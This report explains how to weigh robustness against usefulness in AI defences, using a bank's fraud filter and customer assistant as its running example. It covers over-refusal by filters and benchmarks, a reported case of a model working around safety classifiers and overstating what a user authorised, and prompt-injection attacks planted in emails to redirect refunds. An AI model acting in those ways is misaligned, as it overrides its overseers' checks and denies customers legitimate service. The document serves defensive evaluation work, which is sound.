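Suppose the bank's assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It therefore stops 95 attacks but also blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests. Fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are malicious, yet a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 99.5% accurate.

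| Malicious requests per million | Share of attacks caught | Share of legitimate requests flagged | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 9,500 | about 4,950 | 66% |

Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of blocks that are correct, because attacks are so rare, but cutting false flags to a tenth raises it a great deal. The last row shows why a filter can look far better in a test than in service. Testers often use a set in which a large share of the requests are attacks, so most of the blocks are correct.

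A filter can be a good choice even if few of its blocks are correct, depending on the harm it prevents. The bank blocks about 53 legitimate requests for each attack it stops. That may be too many if the typical attack gets the assistant to say something rude, but well worth accepting if the typical attack empties an account.

The bank can also refuse fewer legitimate customers by checking flagged requests again before it blocks them. If a second check clears 95% of the legitimate requests and still blocks 95% of the flagged attacks, about 250 customers and 90 attackers are blocked. The share of correct blocks rises to about 26%, and the slower second check runs on only about 5,100 of the million requests. These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag requests for containing the word "scam", the second will clear very few of the legitimate ones.

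### Anthropic's filters of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic built a filter system of this general kind to stop people from using its models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version. The developers write a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not discuss, and use a language model to generate training examples from it. They train one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the answer as the model produces it, so the system can stop an answer partway through. They also train the classifiers on many harmless requests to reduce false refusals.

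On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by about 23%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the extra refusals and computation limited how widely the system could be deployed.

Testers then found ways past it because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer, and each could look harmless without the other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they added a smaller model to screen all traffic and pass on to the classifier only what looked suspicious.

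The first check in the final system is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes while answering. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

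| System | Computing, with the older system as 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

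Here, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. If the older system added 23% to the cost of running the model, the newest would add less than 1%.

The new refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for an older-style system. The reduction looks larger in their comparison with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The newest system also refuses more than the two systems before it. All these rates include refusals of real attacks, so the rates of false refusals are somewhat lower. Anthropic measured the 0.05% by running the filter on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. The bank could do the same before switching on its own filter.

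The gain in robustness over the two-classifier cascade is also uncertain, because it is based on one vulnerability. If the newest system were no better than the cascade, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found one vulnerability or none nearly half the time. The evidence for a gain over the oldest system is stronger, since that result would occur only about 12% of the time if the newest system were no better. Expert testers outside the bounty programme broke the cascade across all the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

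To limit false refusals, the probe's score is averaged over 16 tokens during training, so that one alarming word does not cause a whole answer to be flagged, and confident false alarms carry a heavy penalty. The mistakes of the probe and the separate classifier are more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than using either alone. This is some evidence that choosing checks that work differently can reduce the shared failures that Vassilev and colleagues warn about.

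Attackers can also get worse answers when a filter forces them to disguise their requests, even if the filter fails to stop them. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, and it normally scored 74.2%. When they wrapped the questions in two of the disguises that had beaten the older filters, it scored 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce the quality of the answers less.

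None of these figures applies to the bank. The filters cover weapons, which few customers raise with their bank, but a fraud filter would have to work on a subject customers raise all the time.

### Measuring false refusals

Researchers usually measure false refusals with prompts that look harmful but aren't. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts, including a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would have no false refusals. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when run with its original safety instructions.

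Newer models can learn to handle 250 well-known prompts, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the models handle other subjects. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate about 80,000 prompts for *OR-Bench*, including roughly 1,000 hard ones and a separate set of 600 harmful ones. Among the models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The correlation describes models from different developers, so it doesn't prove that any one developer has to accept more false refusals to gain safety. It does mean the bank should never look at a supplier's refusal rate on harmful prompts alone.

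Refusal rates on these benchmarks are higher than those ordinary users experience, because nearly every benchmark prompt is a borderline case. A model could refuse 10% of such prompts but only 0.01% of prompts in real use. The benchmarks are more useful for comparing models, or two versions of one model, and for finding the subjects on which a model is too cautious.

The refusal rate also depends on which part of the system is tested. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, though it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted users. The public gets the same model under the name Fable 5.1, with additional filters for biology and cybersecurity, which Anthropic says will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. A customer who expected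 Mythos's low refusal rate from Fable would be misled, especially if they worked in security.

For its assistant, the bank would need its own set of safe prompts that resemble fraud, such as a customer asking how criminals clone cards, a shopkeeper asking what a stolen card looks like in the records, or a daughter asking about odd transfers she has found on her father's account. It would also need a sample of real requests to measure how often such questions come up.

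### When a weaker model answers instead

On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a request to Fable 5.1 that the filters flag goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. The user still gets an answer, though it may be worse. On hacking tasks, the filters trigger so consistently that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does.

Fable and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so the difference between their scores shows how much the filters reduce performance. Papers on hardened image classifiers almost never provide such a comparison. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity filters, even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

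A loss of five points may seem large for filters that rarely misfire on ordinary requests. Part of the explanation may be that an agent takes many steps to finish one task, and a filter can interrupt any of them. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of steps, independently of one another, it will interrupt about 22% of tasks that take 50 steps:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

A filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of steps would interrupt about 2.5% of 50-step tasks if the flags were independent. The true share may be lower, because a task that triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again. But a false-refusal rate measured on single questions can badly understate how often the filter interrupts an agent's tasks.

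Users may not notice when a different model answers their request. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch from the earlier Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Most testers used the programming interface, where a flagged request got no answer unless the tester had turned on the fallback. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 without the older model, while others scored what a user would receive. A bank needs the second score, and the supplier's contract should require a notice whenever another model has answered.

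The fallback model also has to withstand attack. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If the bank sends suspicious messages to an older assistant, it may be sending attackers to the weaker of the two.

Developers can recover some of the lost usefulness by narrowing what a filter covers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked. Anthropic still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the requests blocked earlier were ones Anthropic was willing to answer, much as in the base-rate example.

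In cybersecurity, Anthropic set a similar limit on Fable 5.1. The model is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Some honest researchers also have only the compiled program, so they can't use the model for this work. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch but still triggers its filters more readily than Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking. The company deliberately chose the wider margin while it works on the filters.

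Suppliers often publish figures for only one side of this trade-off. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, its new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak that had prompted American export controls. This figure covers a single known technique, and a buyer would also want to know how many harmless requests the classifier blocked.

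### Protecting agents

A bank's agent that reads emails and issues refunds is exposed to prompt injection. The main question for users is how many tasks the agent still finishes once the bank has protected it.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 97 tasks in settings such as email, travel booking and online banking. It also includes 629 security tests in which material the agent reads contains a planted instruction. It measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

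Without any defence, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed about 69% of the tasks when nobody attacked it, and attacks succeeded about half the time. A detector that scanned incoming material for planted instructions cut attack success to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only about 41% of its tasks. A bank that looked only at the attack success rate would have missed this drop in completed tasks.

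Another defence blocked attacks about as well but let the agent complete far more of its tasks. The model selected the tools the task required before reading any outside material, and the system switched off the rest. Attack success fell to about 7%, and the agent still completed slightly more than 70% of its tasks. Repeating the user's request after each step raised task completion to about 85%, but attack success fell only to about 28%. A defence can therefore improve performance, in this case probably because the repetition kept the model on task.

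These results come from a fixed set of attacks on a model that is now old, and an attacker who knew the defence would probably succeed more often. Switching off tools also fails when the task and the attack need the same tool. If a customer asks the assistant to read an email and refund the charge it describes, the refund tool has to stay on, and an attacker could plant an instruction in the email to redirect the money.

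*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich that deals with this by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model reads the email and extracts the details the program needs, such as an amount, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against the operator's rules. The bank's rule might allow refunds only to the card used for the payment, so the software would reject an account number taken from an email.

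On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Unlike a filter's success rate, CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the attack. If the rules are right and the software enforces them, a planted instruction cannot trigger a forbidden action. It can still cause a false summary of the email, which no rule about actions would catch.

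Besides losing the seven points, CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, and somebody at the bank has to write and maintain the rules. Tasks whose steps depend on what an email says are also hard to plan in advance. For example, "Do whatever the customer asks in this message" is a normal instruction to give a human clerk, but CaMeL is designed to resist instructions of this kind.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems on the assumption that an agent exposed to untrusted material may be hijacked, and limiting the damage it could do. Suppose the bank lets its assistant issue refunds of up to $50 without approval and sends larger requests to an employee. If customers request 2,000 refunds a day and 15% exceed the limit, employees have to review 300 a day, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each. A customer who applies on Friday evening may wait until Monday. Raising the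 limit to $100 would shorten the queue but double the most an attacker could take in one refund.

Approval requests also lose their value if there are too many, because employees start to click through. And an agent may look for a way round a restriction that stops it from finishing its task. Anthropic monitored its internal use and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The model did this to complete the user's task, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. This gives the bank a reason to enforce the refund limit in the payment software, where the assistant cannot change it, and not only in the assistant's instructions.

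### Removing a capability instead of guarding it

Filters and permissions leave a model's abilities intact and control who can use them. Anthropic still takes this approach with its November 2026 models. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Honest specialists therefore have to apply and wait for access, and those whom Anthropic turns down cannot use the restricted capability.

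This approach depends on the developer running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall it. Guardrails trained into such a model may also be weak. When the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to NIST. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

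Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data and 33.3% for the older K3.

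The removal therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. A likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to improve. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether the removal also reduced the model's ordinary coding ability, because they have no Terminal-Bench score for the version trained on all the data. Vassilev and colleagues warn that removing training data can harm a model's performance on new kinds of input and its ability to detect harmful content.

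Removing a skill from a model spares users false refusals, since it doesn't rely on a filter to separate legitimate users from malicious ones. But a security team that downloads K3.1 Pro to test its own bank's systems gets the same weakened model as a criminal, and Moonshot cannot restore the missing skill for the team by checking its credentials. A determined attacker, meanwhile, might be able to train some of the skill back in.

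The bank's assistant has no need to exploit software, so the bank would lose nothing by choosing a model that can't. But the assistant does need to know about fraud. If it had never learned how scams work, it could not coach a criminal or warn a customer who is about to send his savings to a scammer.

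## Testing so that robustness and performance can be compared

A test helps the bank judge a defence only if it measures, on the same version of the system, how the defence affects both attackers and honest customers. Published results often don't allow this comparison. Vassilev and colleagues write that results on attacks and defences are routinely incomparable because researchers use different assumptions and methods. The bank can avoid much of this problem in its own tests by writing down its assumptions before it starts.

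### Writing the threat model

The threat model comes first because it determines which attacks count. It should include a budget and a definition of success, since almost any system fails if the attacker has unlimited attempts. These are invented examples for the fraud classifier and for a customer assistant that can issue refunds:

| Part of the threat model | Fraud classifier | Customer assistant |
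|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a fraudulent payment through | Get a refund sent to the attacker's account |
| Knowledge | Whether each payment goes through | The bank's help pages and the public chat |
| What the attacker can change | Amount, time, shop and device, but not the account's history | The text of an email that the assistant will read |
| Budget | 50 stolen cards, 20 payments on each | 1,000 emails |
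| Success | At least $200 taken before the bank reacts | Any refund to an account the customer did not name |

The bank may want to give its testers more knowledge than it expects criminals to have. If the system resists testers who know exactly how a defence works, it should also resist criminals with the same budget who know less. Secrecy is also weak protection, because criminals can practise on a different model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks that beat the more robust models in the competition were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones.

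The limits on what the attacker can change should still be realistic, so that the bank doesn't give up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody could carry out.

### Measuring failures and ordinary work on one version

The testers then need a rule for what counts as a failure. Suppose a planted instruction makes the assistant request a refund to a criminal's account, but the payment software rejects the request. The attack fooled the model but took no money. The bank should count these blocked requests separately from completed thefts, since developers need the first number and managers need the second.

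Attack success rates also need to be measured separately for each kind of harm. Suppose that attacks meant to make the assistant send a harmless email succeed 60% of the time, and attacks meant to empty an account succeed 2% of the time, for an average of 31%. A fix that halves the first rate lowers the average to 16% without making any account safer. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), which describes tests on an AI agent, recommends looking at results task by task for this reason.

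The bank measures ordinary performance on the same version that the testers attack. For the classifier, it measures the share of frauds caught and of honest payments blocked, and for the assistant, completed tasks, false refusals, speed and cost. A version includes the model's instructions, filters, tools, permissions and any fallback model, because changing one of these can alter both sets of results. A compressed copy of the model also counts as a separate version. Suppliers often compress models by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues report that this can weaken resistance to attack, so a supplier's test of the full model doesn't cover a compressed copy.

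MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has drafted a jailbreak benchmark that measures each model with and without an attack. The test, described in *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), gives a model 1,200 hazardous prompts and then altered versions of them, and one automated judge assesses all the answers. The fall in the share of safe answers is called the "Resilience Gap". Across 39 openly available models, safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07% on average. No model did better under attack, and 35 received a lower grade.

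The gap between results before and after an attack can mislead a reader who doesn't also see the starting level. Before any attack, the models gave safe answers to 59% of prompts about sexual content and 89% of prompts about hate. Under attack, those shares fell by 6 points and 26 points respectively. The smaller drop for sexual content partly reflects its lower starting level.

The judge's mistakes may also account for some of the 20-point fall under attack. On a check set altered with the attack techniques, the judge passed 17.1% of harmful answers as safe and marked 29.7% of safe answers as harmful. If it had marked safe answers as harmful that often on the unaltered prompts, even perfectly safe models would have scored only about 70%, but the average was nearly 80%. The judge must therefore make this mistake less often when there is no attack. Goel and colleagues write that they would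 not accept a judge this inaccurate in the finished benchmark.

A larger problem for the bank is that a refusal counts as a safe answer, so a model that refused every request would score 100% both times and have no gap. Goel and colleagues also note that an altered prompt can confuse a model into giving a harmless answer, so a less capable model may look more robust. The bank therefore has to run its own legitimate requests through the same version, including customers' questions about scams.

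### Benchmarks, expert testers and bounties

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest way to attack a system repeatedly. The bank can run the same attacks on every version overnight and compare the results directly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, suggests automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. But because the attacks are already known, a supplier can train a model to resist them without making it much harder to attack in other ways.

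Expert red teams look for new attacks. In the contest that CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. That averages about 19,000 attempts per model, far more than a small bank's team could make by hand. The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and the more capable ones were not always more secure. The bank can learn more from these differences than from the fact that every model eventually failed.

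In a bug bounty, the organisation pays outsiders for each flaw they report, which brings in people with skills the bank's own team may lack. However, the number of reports depends on the reward and on how many people take part. A month without a report may mean that the assistant is hard to break or that nobody tried, so the bank should log attempts as well as successes.

These methods work best together. The bank could run a benchmark on every version, pay experts to attack the one or two versions it might release, and add whatever they find to the benchmark.

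The people who develop a defence shouldn't be the only ones who test it. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but note that this is difficult and slow, so many evaluations are less rigorous than they should be. Defences often look very powerful at first and then quickly fail against attacks their developers had not foreseen. Developers tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence. An outside team should receive a full description of the defence and enough time to attack it, and its fee should not depend on the result.

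### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, reported that in the agent tests of January 2025 the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%, against the same model. Someone who saw only the first figure would have thought that the agent resisted about nine attacks in ten.

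The testers developed their attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another. Otherwise, a high success rate may only reflect the effort the testers put into a few cases. The bank should also keep the second set from the people who build the defence.

Two checks can reveal a weak attack. The first is to remove the limits on what the attacker can change. If testers may alter every detail of a fraudulent payment, including the account's history, they can make it identical to an honest one, and the classifier should let it through about 99% of the time. If it still blocks half of these payments, the attack program is faulty and its earlier results can't be trusted. The second is to compare attacks made with and without knowledge of the model. Testers who can see inside the model have probably made a mistake if they do worse than those who can't.

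Adaptive testing makes comparison harder. If testers spend a month attacking the hardened classifier and a day attacking the original, the original may look safer only because they spent less time on it. The bank should give testers the same time and resources for both versions, and also run one fixed set of attacks on both for a cleaner comparison. Adaptive testing is still useful because it gives a better idea of what a determined criminal could do.

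Testers can also measure how much it costs to break a system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost is easier to compare with a threat model than a success rate is. For example, if breaking the assistant costs $5,000 each time and refunds are capped at $50, few criminals will try it.

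### How much a clean result proves

Many tests give each attack one attempt per case, but criminals can try again. Suppose an attack works once in 100 tries on average, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The bank's report would give an attack success rate of 1%, although an attacker with 100 tries would more likely than not get in.

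A test without any successes also proves less than it seems to. If the true success rate were 1%, testers would still see 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. After 300 failures, they can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a success, the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | At that rate, chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
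|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The bound only covers attacks like the ones in the test. If a tester makes 300 versions of one prompt by changing a word or two, the results are closer to one independent trial than to 300. Results from old attacks also can't bound the success rate of a new one, however many attempts fail.

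Real attempts are often not independent. In the 2025 agent tests, the average success rate over five tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The actual rate was probably lower because attempts nearly always fail in some cases and succeed easily in others. A calculation from the average can therefore be badly wrong, so a bank that wants to know what repeated attempts can achieve should make them and report the results for each case.

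Measurements of ordinary performance also need an uncertainty range, and they may need a larger sample than measurements of attack success. If 70 of 200 disguised frauds get past the hardened classifier, the attack success rate is 35%, give or take about 7 percentage points, which is clearly better than the original model's 70%. But in samples of 1,000 honest payments, the original would block about 5 and the hardened model about 10, and chance could easily produce that difference. With 100,000 payments, the counts would be about 500 and 1,000, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. A bank that tests both models on a few hundred payments will see the gain in security but may miss the harm to customers.

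For language models, the choice of questions adds further uncertainty. An average score describes performance on the benchmark's questions, but the bank wants to know how well the model will answer all the questions its customers might ask. NIST's report AI 800-3 proposes statistical models that estimate how hard each question is and how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. NIST tried them on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and found that they could measure the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

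### Retesting after each fix

A fix creates a new version, so the bank has to measure everything again. Suppose attacks on the assistant succeed 12% of the time, and it completes 88% of its tasks. The developers tighten its handling of emails. The old attacks now succeed only 2% of the time, but the assistant completes just 71% of its tasks because it has begun to ignore legitimate requests in customers' emails. The testers then study the fix and find attacks that succeed 9% of the time. The fix has therefore reduced attack success by 3 percentage points, rather than the 10 points the old attacks suggested, and reduced task completion by 17.

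Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring both properties in this way for any new defence and plotting the results on a chart with one axis for each. They concede that this makes testing more expensive. To limit the cost, the bank can run the automated tests after every fix and call in the experts only for versions that pass.

A test set becomes less reliable the more often developers use it to choose between versions. If the developers test twenty fixes against the same 300 attacks and keep the one that does best, part of its good score is luck. The bank should hold back some attacks and some ordinary requests and use them only once, to test the version it intends to release.

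### What a proof can certify

Testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. Formal verification and randomised smoothing can rule out some failures, but only for precisely defined changes to the input.

Suppose the bank attacks its classifier with 1,000 known frauds. Testers get 300 of them past it, and a verifier proves that no permitted change could hide another 500. The remaining 200 are unresolved, so the classifier would catch between 50% and 70% of the frauds under this threat model. Stronger attacks could lower the top of that range, and better proofs could raise the bottom.

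The computation needed for exact verification grows quickly with the size of the network. Many neural networks consist of units that either pass on a signal or output zero. To prove how a network behaves over a range of inputs, the verifier may have to check both cases for each unit that could do either. With 30 such units, there are 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Good verifiers can skip most of them, but exact proofs remain practical mainly for small networks. Faster methods calculate limits on how much the output can change. They can handle larger networks but sometimes fail to prove a property that is true.

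Randomised smoothing works with much larger classifiers because it only needs to run the model many times. The system adds random noise to an input, classifies thousands of noisy copies and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the most common answer comes up with probability at least p, where p is more than a half, then no change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here the size of a change is its straight-line distance from the original input. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

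The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the calculation for clean results applies too. If 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99% with 95% confidence, and the certificate covers changes up to 2.3σ. If 30,000 copies all agree, p is at least 99.99% with the same confidence, and the limit rises to 3.7σ. A hundred times as much computing therefore extends the guarantee by only about 60%. More noise would extend it further, but would lower accuracy by making inputs harder to recognise.

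The certificate applies to the smoothed system, not to the original model, so the bank would have to classify hundreds of noisy copies of every payment, both in live use and in the test, and measure accuracy and speed with the noise switched on. Straight-line distance also suits image pixels better than payments. Adding a little noise to a device type or a shop's category means nothing, and a jump from $200 to $2,000 would be far outside most certificates.

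| Method | What a good result establishes | Size of model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | No permitted change alters this answer | Mainly small networks | Can grow exponentially with the number of units |
| Approximate verification | The same, though some true cases stay unproved | Larger networks, but far below today's language models | Lower, with weaker limits for bigger networks |
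| Randomised smoothing | With stated confidence, no change up to a certain size alters this answer | Any classifier the bank can afford to run many times | Hundreds to tens of thousands of runs per input |
| Attack testing | The attacks in the test failed | Any | Testers' time and computing |

Vassilev and colleagues write that formal methods are not widely used because their cost is very high, and that even fields such as avionics and cryptography use them mainly where regulations require it. For AI, they want more research on proofs for large models and on keeping up with rapid changes to a system. A bank that retrains its fraud classifier every month, for example, would need a new proof each time.

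A comparable proof is unlikely any time soon for the bank's customer assistant, because nobody can define every change an attacker might make to an email. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Goel and colleagues quote a planned update to the ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI, according to which nobody can prevent jailbreaks entirely. Testing is still worthwhile because it can block many attacks and make the rest too difficult for most attackers, but the bank needs its refund limit for the attacks that get through.

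### Attempts to standardise testing

Public bodies have published more guidance on measuring ordinary performance than on measuring resistance to attack. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, excludes evaluations of agents and red teaming, including the parts of red teaming that testers can automate, such as checking refusals. A bank that followed it would have no instructions for testing its AI assistant against attacks.

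In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a testing platform called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations submit a dataset and a task, and developers volunteer models for testing. Because the data stay secret, developers can't train their models on the answers. Every model is tested on the same data and scored the same way. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and they measure task performance but not robustness to attack. The same arrangement could suit attack testing, because suppliers would find it harder to prepare for secret attacks.

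NIST has also drafted a method for organisations that need to design their own tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage process in which an organisation starts from its own goals and builds a set of test events to measure what matters to it. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The bank could build one event around planted instructions and another around ordinary customer requests, and run the same assistant through both. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

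In 2025, NIST outlined a high-level standard on AI testing, which it hopes an American committee will propose to SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. The outline describes a framework to help organisations design suitable tests, and avoids prescribing particular methods because these are changing so fast. NIST intends the standard to work alongside present and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. If SC 42 takes it up, NIST will have no more influence over the result than any other contributor. Such a standard would give the bank and its suppliers a common way to plan tests, but probably not a common set of attacks.

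MLCommons has come closest to a common set. It planned to release a full version of its jailbreak benchmark in early 2026, but that February it instead published version 0.7, a method for building benchmarks (MLCommons, 2026). The method sorts attacks by how they work, with each attack in exactly one category, so that two testers can check whether they covered the same kinds of attack. It keeps the paired runs with and without an attack. It also calls for checking the automated judge separately on each family of attacks, since a good average can hide a family on which the judge is nearly always wrong. The method covers only single prompts, so the bank would still need its own tests for longer conversations and for instructions planted in emails.

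## Choosing a balance and recording the reasons

Once the bank has measured accuracy and robustness on the same versions of a system, it can discard any version that another one beats on both. The choice among the rest depends on how often attackers strike, how much harm each kind of error does and who bears that harm. NIST's catalogue of attacks supplies a method for discarding versions but not for choosing among those that remain. In it, Vassilev and colleagues "deliberately" leave aside how organisations should decide in light of the evidence on attacks and defences. They also make no recommendation on risk tolerance, because it depends so heavily on the application.

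### Discarding candidates that lose on both measures

Suppose the bank wants a classifier to handle disputed card charges. A customer fills in a form and uploads a receipt, and the model decides whether to refund the money. Criminals doctor some claims to get refunds they aren't owed. The bank has three candidates, with invented test results:

| Candidate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
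| A | 95% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 55% |
| C | 88% | 50% |

Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against robustness. On that plot, B scores higher than C on both measures, so the bank can drop C without deciding how much either property matters. The remaining options, A and B, form the Pareto front.

The plot does not show whether A or B is the better choice, because it leaves out how many claims are honest, how many are doctored, and how much harm an error does in each group. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy on honest claims (clean accuracy) by 5 points and raises accuracy on doctored claims (robust accuracy) by 45 points. If criminals doctor only one claim in 100,000, the bank would wrongly decide about 5,000 more honest claims to have a better chance of stopping that one.

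Vassilev and colleagues therefore write in their catalogue that in most cases there is "no mathematically best trade-off", and that organisations may have to set priorities according to the system and its use. The slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) add the organisation's business to these considerations. They also call it impossible to maximise accuracy and robustness together, whereas the catalogue says only that it may not be possible. The catalogue's wording is safer, because on some data one candidate may be both the most accurate and the most robust, and then the bank has no trade-off to make.

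Even dropping C takes some care, because the points on the plot are estimates. If testers try only 200 doctored claims on each model, B's 5-point lead in robust accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, so C may be more robust. Testing 2,000 claims on each would shrink the margin to about 3 points. B's lead also holds only for the attacks in the test, so the bank needs a separate plot for each threat model.

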